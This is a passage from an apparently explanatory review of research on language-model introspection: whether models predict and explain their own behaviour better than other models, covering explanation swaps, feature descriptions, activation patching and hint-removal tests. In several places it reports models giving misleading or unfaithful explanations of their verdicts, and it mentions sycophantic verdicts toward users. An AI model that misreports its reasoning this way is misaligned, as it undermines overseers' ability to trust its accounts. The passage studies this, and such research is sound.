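In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether they themselves, and each other, would answer exam questions correctly. When given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would score about the same.

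A better measure is how often a predictor rates a question the target gets right above one it gets wrong, with .5 expected from guessing. For Llama's answers, Llama scored .747 and Qwen .753. For Qwen's answers, Qwen scored .763 and Llama .732. Qwen had a small advantage in predicting its own answers, and Llama had none. Tests with other models, including some without fine-tuning, showed no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' work better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

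In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either the target or another model read the question. The target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed were also good signs that another would. The researchers suspected that this agreement was hiding a real difference between the two sources of activations.

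Ashuach and colleagues then scored the classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much like the two pairs that separated A from B. The target's own activations now gave slightly better predictions on factual questions for all three models in the main study, but no advantage in mathematics. They suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model can recall, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

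A model's activations can therefore contain information about its own memory that another model's activations lack. But in this experiment a classifier extracted that information, and nobody asked the model to report it. Xiao and colleagues did ask, but they scored all the questions together, so agreement between models could have hidden a small advantage in their results too.

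## Swapping written explanations between models

People usually ask a model for its reasons in prose. Prose explanations are harder to score than a reported weight or a yes-or-no prediction because there is no correct explanation to compare them with. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by how much they helped a predictor anticipate the target's next decision. They then replaced each explanation with another model's and checked whether the predictor did worse. The models they tested had no special training for the task, unlike those that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned to predict behaviour.

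### Predicting the next verdict

In one published example, the target model predicted that a man with chest pain did not have heart disease. The main factors it listed were the type of chest pain, no angina during exercise, and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar.

The predictor then guesses, with and without the explanation, what the target will conclude about a second man, who differs from the first only in having high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol. The prompt describes the target as a doctor and tells the predictor to follow the doctor's reasoning even where the predictor disagrees with it. A guess counts as correct if it matches the target's actual answer, whether or not either man was really ill.

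An explanation based largely on normal blood pressure suggests that the verdict might change for the second man, while one based almost entirely on the type of chest pain suggests that it won't. Without an explanation, the predictor has only the first verdict and its own idea of how a doctor would reason.

In six of the seven datasets, both cases are existing records that differ in at most two features. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars that the researchers generated. Earlier tests often used invented cases, which can be impossible. For example, the method of Matton and colleagues changes one feature at a time. When the researchers applied it to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

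A second case can also differ too much from the first. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which Chen, Zhong and colleagues set out this kind of test for language models. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation is little help unless the predictor also has the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

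Chen and colleagues measured the predictor's accuracy only with the explanation, so their score did not show how many guesses would have been right anyway. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy without the explanation, then divide by the room for improvement. They call the result the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

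Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations, so its accuracy could rise by at most 30 percentage points. If explanations raise it to about 80.3%, the gain is 34.2%, or roughly a third of the possible improvement. A gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means the predictor did better without them.

### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 and Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and the driving dilemmas. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, 7,000 in all. Five models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged the predictors' results.

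Every model's explanations helped the predictors, which were right 64–75% of the time without them and 70–82% with them. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the most capable models did not clearly have the largest gains. The gain was 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 33.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

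No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. To find the upper limit, the researchers had two models answer the second question in each pair many times, then calculated the score of a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while their actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

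The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so that model's explanations made its moral choices harder to predict.

An explanation counted as *highly misleading* if all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6–9% for the larger models listed. One example is GPT-5.2's explanation of the dilemma in which it killed the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 gave much the same explanation and made the same reversal, so swapping the two models' explanations here could have misled the predictors just as badly.

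In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, explaining that this was mainly because she was an executive. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, education and hours, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the whole income dataset, however, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words, rather than covering up prejudice.

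The rate of highly misleading explanations includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation and cases in which the target's answer changed by chance, so it doesn't exactly measure how often explanations harm predictions.

The helpful explanations are open to a similar doubt. Without explanations, the predictors predicted a change of verdict too often. When the target gave the same verdict twice, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time. With the explanation, this fell to 18%, and the other four predictors also improved. An argument against heart disease may simply make a predictor more likely to predict a second "no", whichever model wrote the argument. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for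 the other three.

Explanations can help even when they discourage the predictor from repeating the first answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, and the explanations generally made language-model predictors less likely to repeat that answer. The benefit varied with the predictor and with how the researchers had altered the questions. Averaged over the conditions, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. These predictors could decline to guess, so part of the rise may have come from declining less often.

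The same study included 28 human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would class police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer. On the volunteers' questions, a language-model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report all come from language-model predictors, so they may be weak evidence of how much a person would learn.

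### Exchanging the explanations

If any sensible argument for the same verdict helps a predictor, it shouldn't matter which model wrote the argument. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each target's explanation with one from a *donor*, a model from a different family that had given the same verdict on the same case. The predictor still had to guess the target's next verdict.

In the paper's example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in her thirties would soon leave her job in sales. GPT-5.2 gave her short time in the job, two years at most, as its strongest reason. Sonnet emphasised that her salary was low and her position junior for her age and degree. A second employee was the same except that she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave.

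GPT-5.2's explanation leads predictors to expect the longer service to change the verdict, while Sonnet's leads them to expect that an even better-qualified woman in the same poorly paid job will leave too. All five predictors reasoned this way. They predicted each model correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

The main comparison used the top three models in each family, or both models for Gemini. The last column of the table, calculated from the two gains, shows how much of the benefit of the target's own explanations remained after the swap.

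| Target's family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with donor's explanation | Own-model advantage, in percentage points (95% interval) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

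Models' own explanations had an advantage in every family, and none of the intervals includes zero. The donors for Gemma included much stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yet Gemma's own explanations were still slightly better for predicting its behaviour. This is hard to account for if an explanation's usefulness depends only on its writer's ability.

The advantage is small, however. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time without explanations, Qwen's two gains correspond to accuracies of about 80.3% with its own explanations and 79.4% with those of other models that reached the same verdict. That is a difference of nine correct guesses in every thousand. Most of what made Qwen's explanations useful was also present in the other models' explanations.

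Adding the smaller models changed little, except that Gemma's advantage fell to 0.8 points (interval 0.1 to 1.4). The advantage varied by subject, from 4.6 points on breast cancer to 0.9 on the driving dilemmas. Models whose explanations were more useful in general tended to have a larger advantage.

According to the paper's main text, the predictors came from outside both the target's family and the donor's, but the formula in the appendix excludes only relatives of the model that wrote the explanation, so it is unclear which predictors the analysis used. If it followed the formula, Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the five predictors, predicted Qwen's behaviour from the donors' explanations but never from Qwen's own. That could have inflated Qwen's advantage. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because none of the predictors were Claude models and Claude still had an advantage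 of 2.3 points.

### Whether the advantage shows privileged access

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access. They conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The swap does not test that conclusion, because the donor model never tried to explain the target model.

The published prompts ask each model to judge a case and explain its own judgement, without mentioning another model. Sonnet's input did not include GPT-5.2's matching prediction that the saleswoman would leave, or any of GPT-5.2's verdicts on other employees. The researchers later used Sonnet's explanation of its own verdict to predict GPT-5.2's verdicts.

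Suppose two doctors independently decide that a patient is healthy, and we use the first doctor's notes to predict what the second will decide about the next patient. We would expect slightly less accurate predictions than from the second doctor's own notes, since the two may have had different reasons. But a colleague who had worked alongside the second doctor for a year might still explain her decisions as well as she could.

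A stronger test would give the outsider some of the target's other verdicts and ask it to explain the target. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had such verdicts. GPT-5.2's verdicts on a few dozen employees might have been enough to show how much weight it gives to length of service. The researchers already had those verdicts but didn't show them to the donors.

The advantage could also arise without self-examination. GPT-5.2 may have learned from its training data that new employees are the most likely to leave. It would use this belief to predict who will leave, and state it when asked for its reasons. Its explanation would then help predict its next verdict, even if it had no information about how it reached the first. Sonnet's explanation would help less because Sonnet has slightly different beliefs about employment.

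The same problem arose with the American and British models. GPT-5.2's explanation may still be faithful, since the belief about new employees could have produced the verdict. A model could even predict its own behaviour well in this way while misdescribing the calculation behind it.

The belief is about employees, so stating it does not require self-knowledge. The swap result fits this account at least as well as it fits introspection. GPT-5.2's direct use of its beliefs could still be called a weak kind of privileged access, because an outsider has to infer them.

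Using close relatives as donors would help to separate privileged access from differences in belief. Mayne and colleagues left them out, although all 18 models had answered the same questions. A swap between Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, for example, would come closer to the near-copy test that Song and colleagues used. Researchers could also choose donors that agree with the target on almost every case in the dataset, not just the one they explain. If the advantage disappeared, differences in belief would be the likely cause, but if it survived, privileged access would be a much better explanation than it is now.

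In a footnote to a post about the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say more cautiously that introspection is only one possibility, and that models may instead have learned facts about themselves during training. For instance, training on long tasks might reward a model for knowing its own abilities and habits, because this helps it plan. A model with such knowledge could describe its usual behaviour correctly without examining a particular decision.

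### Whether the models were rereading their notes

Most models in the study could write a hidden reasoning trace before replying. The donor never saw the target's trace, so the target's advantage could have come from rereading that trace.

Mayne and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the advantage. They reply that the Gemma 3 models do not write such traces and still had a 1.7-point advantage, which they call an "introspection effect".

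The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, exchanging explanations between the two. Sonnet's advantage was 3.4 points with reasoning off and between 4.9 and 6.5 points with it on, but it did not increase steadily with more reasoning. GPT-5.2's advantage was 8.9 points with reasoning off, though with a wide interval of 4.5 to 13.2, and between 4.7 and 6.6 points with it on.

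These results are good evidence that a model doesn't need a hidden trace to have an advantage. They do not show that the remaining advantage comes from introspection, because it could also come from the model's own beliefs about heart disease and employment, which it has even without a trace.

A visible explanation can also serve as a reasoning trace if it comes before the verdict, because the model can read it before deciding. The model might write that normal blood pressure makes heart disease unlikely, then give the verdict that this sentence supports. If it reasons in the same way about the next patient, the explanation will predict that verdict too. The researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the verdict, so comparing the two orders would show how much of Gemma's advantage depends on this effect. If the advantage were just as large when the verdict came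 first, it could not have come from text that the model had written before deciding.

### The same exchange with reading questions

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) made a similar swap with three smaller models. Each model read a passage, reasoned step by step and answered a question. The predictor, GPT-5 mini, read this reasoning and predicted the target model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each model's reasoning added to the predictor's accuracy, counting only exact matches.

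| Target | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each target's own reasoning helped most. Reasoning from the other two models gave, on average, 87% of that benefit for Llama, 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen. Mayne and colleagues found similar figures with a different task and different models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and that a smaller part was specific to the model.

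The evidence for the model-specific part is weaker here. When Qwen was the target, the gap between its own reasoning and Mistral's was only 5 of 1,204 questions. When the researchers gave credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did. The researchers also do not describe matching the models' first answers, so some of the swapped reasoning may have been less useful simply because it supported an answer the target had not given.

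Their published prompts also show why so much of the benefit carried over. They gave the predictor the questions without the passage, so any reasoning that repeated part of the passage could help. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, the predictor guessed 1890. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it the predictor correctly guessed no answer. Any model that had read the passage could have supplied this information. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the predictors always saw both cases in full, so the explanations could not help by filling in missing facts about the patient.

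Hong and Roth also compared self-explanations with those from a method that did have access to the target's behaviour. It altered parts of the passage and measured how the probability of the target's answer changed. This kind of method, called *feature attribution*, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Hong and Roth then put the highest-scoring sentence into a fixed template stating that the model mainly relied on it.

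| Target | Template quoting the most influential sentence | Target's explanation after answering | Target's reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The template improved the predictor's accuracy far more than the explanations the targets wrote after answering, but less than the targets' step-by-step reasoning. An outside method can therefore explain a model's answer more usefully than the model itself can, at least when the model writes its explanation after answering.

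The template worked partly because it quoted the passage to a predictor that couldn't see it. For Llama, quoting a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, while quoting the most influential one added 16.9, so most of the gain came from choosing the right sentence. But an influential sentence might also contain more of the facts needed for the second question. Giving the predictor the whole passage would show how much of the benefit came from knowing what had influenced the target.

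## Training models to explain their own internal computations

External interpretability methods, such as the feature attribution in Hong and Roth's test, can identify what influenced a model's answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on thousands of questions about a target model's internal workings, each paired with an answer from one of these methods, and then tested them on new questions.

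If several models are trained to explain the internal computations of one of them, the researchers expect the model being explained to give the most accurate explanations. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts this own-model advantage, but the advantage could also have other causes.

The target stays fixed throughout. For each question about it, training adjusts the explainer to reduce this quantity:

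loss = −log P(reference answer | question)

P is the probability the explainer assigns to the reference answer, so the loss falls as P rises. One explainer starts as a copy of the target, and the others start as different models. All train on the same reference answers, so none receives more evidence about the target than the others.

### Describing a feature

The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and updates the list in each of its 32 layers. A single number rarely corresponds to a concept we can name, so researchers look for *features*, which are patterns across the whole list, each also written as 4,096 numbers. To measure how active a feature is at a token, we multiply each number in the token's list by the matching number in the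 feature's list and add up the results.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that finds such features. It learns to rebuild the model's lists of numbers by adding together features from a large dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary contains about 131,000 features per layer. The autoencoder may use only a few features at a time, so many of them each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as city names. The reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia, an online collection where a language model described each feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

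The researchers ask the explainer what the feature means without showing it those texts, and insert the feature itself into the question. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers before its first layer. The feature is also a list of numbers, so it can replace the list for one of the tokens. The explainer then has to say in English what this unfamiliar list means.

A list taken from Llama has no meaning in an unrelated model and may be the wrong length for it. So the researchers added a *projection* for Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which converts the target's lists into lists for the explainer. The projection started random, and the explainer had to learn it along with the task.

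The researchers held back 1,550 features for testing and scored the descriptions in two ways. In one, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the reference. Its scores agreed with a person's judgments of which description in a pair was better 64% of the time, or 81% with partial credit for near misses.

The other measure, the simulator score, does not use the reference. A language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be at each word of a text. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the feature's real activity. In this invented example, "city names" is a better description than "Asian cities":

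| | She | flew | from | Tokyo | to | Paris | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "city names" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | .997 |
| Predicted from "Asian cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | .686 |

The researchers also tested the explainers on two kinds of list that were not in the training data: the target's complete activations for a token in ordinary web text, and the difference between its activations on two similar sentences. The table gives all scores out of 100, and the last two columns are simulator scores.

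| Explainer | Judge, features | Simulator, features | Complete activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
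| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Reference descriptions | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The target described its own features better than Qwen did, by 5.9 points with the judge and 4.5 with the simulator. It also beat the 70B model with a random projection, although that model has about nine times as many weights as the target. The gap between the target and Qwen was much wider for complete activations, where Qwen scored less than half as high. Even the untrained target did better there than Qwen or the 70B model, but its score is inflated because the researchers tried five insertion strengths and kept the best result.

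The reference descriptions are unreliable. They scored slightly lower with the simulator than the target's own descriptions did, so the explainer had learned to improve on its training data. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its reference description was about technical and computational terms. The explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the judge gave that description a score of zero. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with a score of zero and attributed only about 27% to the explainer's mistakes, 43.5% to poor reference descriptions, and the rest to mistakes by the judge or to features that are hardly ever active.

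The judge scored every explainer against the same faulty references, so the faults probably didn't cause Qwen's deficit. But they make small differences in the judge's scores hard to interpret, including those between the target and related models.

### Whether the advantage comes from a shared format

Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as the target and very similar training, described the target's features about as well as the target did. It scored 0.8 points higher with the judge and within half a point of the target on the other measures. By the standard that Song and colleagues used, which compares a model with a near-copy of itself, the target has no clear advantage on this task.

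The target beat its instruction-trained version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by 2 to 3 points on the simulator measures, but not on the judge's scores. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-trained version described the target's features better than the target did. The judge's scores were 57.1 for the instruction-trained version, 43.5 for the target and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The hypothesis as stated was therefore wrong for Gemma, although the target again beat an unrelated model. Li and colleagues think the abilities Gemma gained from instruction training mattered more than the small changes to its activations.

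These results suggest that an explainer benefits from receiving activations in a format it can already use. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B may use nearly the same format, while Qwen has to learn the conversion during training. An explainer that shares the target model's format doesn't necessarily have more information about that model's computations.

The two versions of the 70B model test this idea. One version started with a projection already trained on ordinary web text to convert the target's activations into something close to what the 70B model would have produced for the same text. This training involved no explanations, yet it raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1, closing about five sixths of the gap with the target. It closed the whole gap on the simulator score for features, more than half the gap for complete activations and about two fifths for differences.

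The remaining gap might reflect something only the target can use, or it might come from the imperfect conversion. The average correlation between a feature's activity in the target and its activity in the other model was about .94 for Llama-3-8B, .89 for the Instruct version, .54 for the 70B model after conversion and almost zero for Qwen. Models with activations more similar to the target's generally gave better descriptions.

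In early experiments, Li and colleagues took features from other parts of the target model, and the explainers had difficulty learning to describe them. The researchers suspect that a feature has to be inserted into the same kind of place it came from. If so, a model can have trouble explaining its own activations when it receives them in an unfamiliar form.

Li and colleagues treat similarity as one way of measuring how much access an explainer has, not as an alternative to privileged access. Singh and colleagues disagree, arguing that the advantage follows from the architecture. In their view, a model always works in its own format while another model needs a conversion, so the result does not show that the model can examine itself in a special way. They also point out that a model uses its activations to judge whether text is positive or negative, which nobody calls introspection.

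This dispute is partly about what "privileged access" means. If it means information that an outsider cannot use, Llama-3-8B's scores count against it, because Llama-3-8B could apparently use the same information. If it only means that some models can read a given activation better than others, the evidence for it is good. Such an advantage would be useful to anyone who wants descriptions of a model's features.

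### How much training the explainers need

The target also learned faster. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, it scored about 54 points with the judge, which was 71% of its final score. Qwen scored about 25, or 35% of its lower final score. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5 but required the full dictionary, so the target nearly matched that method with less than a hundredth of the data.

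Needing little training is useful in practice because reference descriptions take a lot of resources to produce. Li and colleagues speculate that the target needs so little because it can reuse circuits it already has. But Qwen had to learn a projection from scratch as well as the task, so a difference in format would also slow it down. Giving Qwen a pre-trained projection, as Li and colleagues did for the 70B model, would show how much of the delay comes from the difference in format.

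Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, offer some support for the idea that the ability is already there. They left the model's weights alone and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of numbers that alters a feature before it enters the model. The simplest useful version was:

altered feature = α × feature + b

Here α is a single number and b is a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, so training set only 4,097 numbers. About 85% of the improvement from the best adapter came from b. Since b is the same for every feature, it cannot contain a separate description of each one. Training apparently mostly taught the adapter to present features in a form that the model could put into words.

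With a 70B model, text written to fit the adapter's descriptions activated the right feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written to fit the reference descriptions. On another test, which measured how well a description helped to recognise text that activated the feature, the best adapter for the 8B model only matched the references. The main comparisons were with reference descriptions and untrained methods, so they do not show whether another model could have done as well.

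### Predicting the effect of changing an activation

A feature description covers what activates the feature, but not how the model uses it. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of *activation patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another run. Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California used this kind of intervention.

Suppose the target model is given "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of countries to choose from, and answers "France". The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of". They take its activations at one token of the Rome text, averaged over a block of layers, and put them into the Paris run in the same place. The answer may change to "Italy" if that token is the city's name, but may well stay the same if it is "the".

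The researchers give the explainer the Paris text, the token, the layers and the copied activation, which they insert the same way they inserted features. The explainer must predict whether the answer will change and what it will be. The table shows how often both predictions were correct.

| Target | Target explaining itself | Same, without the copied activation | Other model | Target without training |
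|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% (Llama) | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% (Qwen) | 3.2% |

Qwen and Llama each explained themselves better than the other model explained them. A difference in ability alone can't account for this, because the more capable model would then have been better at explaining both.

The column without the copied activation helps test whether format explains the advantage. Each target kept more than half of its lead over the other model even when only the other model could see the activation, so format can't be the only reason. Withholding the activation from both models would be a fairer test, though, because a badly converted activation might have hindered the other model.

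Some of Qwen's remaining lead may come from sharing the target's normal answers. When patching changes nothing, the correct explanation names the answer the target would have given anyway. Qwen can often get this right by answering the question itself. Llama will get it wrong whenever it has learned a different answer, right or wrong. A near-copy of Qwen would share most of Qwen's answers and might do just as well, but the comparison included only these two models.

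Whether the answer would change at all was easier to predict without information about individual activations. The researchers scored this part separately, giving equal weight to cases with and without a change. In predicting Llama's behaviour, Llama scored 77.5 out of 100 and Qwen scored 75.1. A crude rule that always picks the most common outcome for that kind of token and block of layers would score about 82, higher than either model, based on the counts of test cases in the paper. For instance, a patch to the city's name in an early layer usually changed the answer, while a patch to "is the capital of" in a late layer rarely did. Any explainer model could learn such regularities from the training data. However, the rule uses the listed country that goes with the second text (Italy, in the example), which the explainers were not told. Without that fact, the rule scores about 75, much the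 same as Qwen.

### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

The last task resembles the planted-cue tests that first made researchers suspicious of self-explanations. Here the cue is a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: B", at the end of a multiple-choice exam question. The explainer sees the question and the hint, and has to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to which letter.

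For example, a question might ask which planet is the largest, with Mars as option B and Jupiter as option C. If Qwen answers B with the hint and C without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to C.

Before training, Qwen got both parts right only 30.2% of the time, according to the first version of the paper (November 2025). It predicted that its answer would change in only 0.4% of cases, but removing the hint changed it in about two thirds. After training, Qwen was right 83.4% of the time, according to the revised version (February 2026). A model can therefore learn to report an influence that it would otherwise leave out.

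Llama, trained on the same data about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time. The explainers receive only text, so differences in format cannot explain this gap. The gap is better evidence than the feature descriptions are that a model can explain itself better than another model can.

The source of the advantage is less clear. A fully correct explanation depends on what Qwen would answer without the hint. Qwen can work this out by *self-simulation*, which means predicting its own behaviour by internally working out what it would do. Here it would answer the question as if the hint were not there. Llama can do the same, but it gets its own answer, which may differ from Qwen's. So Qwen may have an advantage in predicting its answer without having any special information about how the hint affected it. Li and colleagues note that this task resembles the one that Binder and colleagues used, because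 it concerns the model's outputs.

Qwen might also simply be better at the task, so it is important to reverse the roles. The first version of the paper did this:

| Target | Qwen as explainer | Llama as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.1% | 18.2% |

In the experiment with hints, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues argued at the time that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. That comparison doesn't isolate self-knowledge, because one target may be easier to predict than the other. The researchers also worded the hints differently for the two targets, and removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in 67% of test cases but Llama's in 37%.

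Llama had also barely learned the task. After training, it chose the right letter no more often than chance, and slightly less often than untrained Llama, which was right 21.0% of the time. Its failure to explain itself is therefore weak evidence about what it could have reported. The two explainers were about equal when scored only on whether Llama's answer would change, at 58.2 for Llama and 59.4 for Qwen.

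Llama's score on Qwen's behaviour rose from 14.6% in the first version to 58.1% in the revision, so the early figures are not a reliable measure of what either model can do. They do show how easily a difference in general ability can hide an own-model advantage or be mistaken for one. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in their own related test, and they describe the published results on hints as mixed.

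### The target stays frozen while the explainer changes

In all three tasks, the explainer is not quite the same model as the one it explains. Fine-tuning changes the explainer's weights, while the researchers keep the original model as the target and score every explanation against it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, but they consider it more useful to explain the original model than to keep the explainer and target identical.

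The difference could matter for the hint task. Suppose the original Qwen would answer C without the hint, but training has changed the explainer so that it would now answer D. The explainer gets the mark only if it reports C, even though D is the correct description of its own current behaviour. A high score therefore shows that the explainer can describe the original model, but it isn't direct evidence that the explainer can describe itself after training.

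Pepper and colleagues avoided the problem for feature descriptions by leaving the model unchanged. For behaviour, there is some evidence that explanations can change along with the explainer. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of a similar model's predictions, and found that the trained models' explanations were often more faithful to their own current behaviour than to the similar model's.

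## Explanations that follow a model's behaviour as it changes

If a fine-tuned model's explanations still describe the model as it was before training, they will mislead anyone who asks about its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations fit its earlier or its current version. The two versions have the same architecture and nearly the same abilities, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing Qwen with Llama.

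### Scoring one explanation against two models

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B and the hint task, in which the explainer predicts whether removing a hint from an exam question would change an answer, and to what. The researchers gave the original Qwen each question with and without the hint and wrote out the correct explanation. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on these explanations. Because this also tends to change how the copy answers the exam questions, they added a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

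loss = −log P(correct explanation of the original | question) + λ × drift

Drift is how far the copy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original's. The number λ controls how strongly training keeps the answers from changing, and the researchers normally set it to 1.

Some answers changed anyway. In the example about the largest planet, the original Qwen answers B with the hint and C without it. If the trained model answers C both times, the correct explanation of its behaviour is that removing the hint would not change the answer, while for the original it is still that the answer would change to C. The researchers scored the trained model's explanations against both, using questions held back from training, so the model had not seen either explanation.

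They repeated the experiment with two other kinds of behaviour. In the first, the model judges whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly. The cue is an opening instruction that presents the post as someone else's story. Without it, the writer may seem to be the user, and a model that flatters users will give a kinder verdict. In the second, the model either answers or refuses a request. The cue describes the user's role, such as a certified sex-education teacher, and the model has to predict whether it would refuse without that description.

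### Which model the explanations fit

On the hint task, the trained model's explanations were exactly right for 78.5% of questions when compared with the original Qwen's behaviour, and for about 88% when compared with its own. The two models behaved alike on most questions, and in those cases a correct explanation fits both, so it can't show which model it describes. Where the correct explanations for the two models differed, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the Reddit posts and 63% on refusals.

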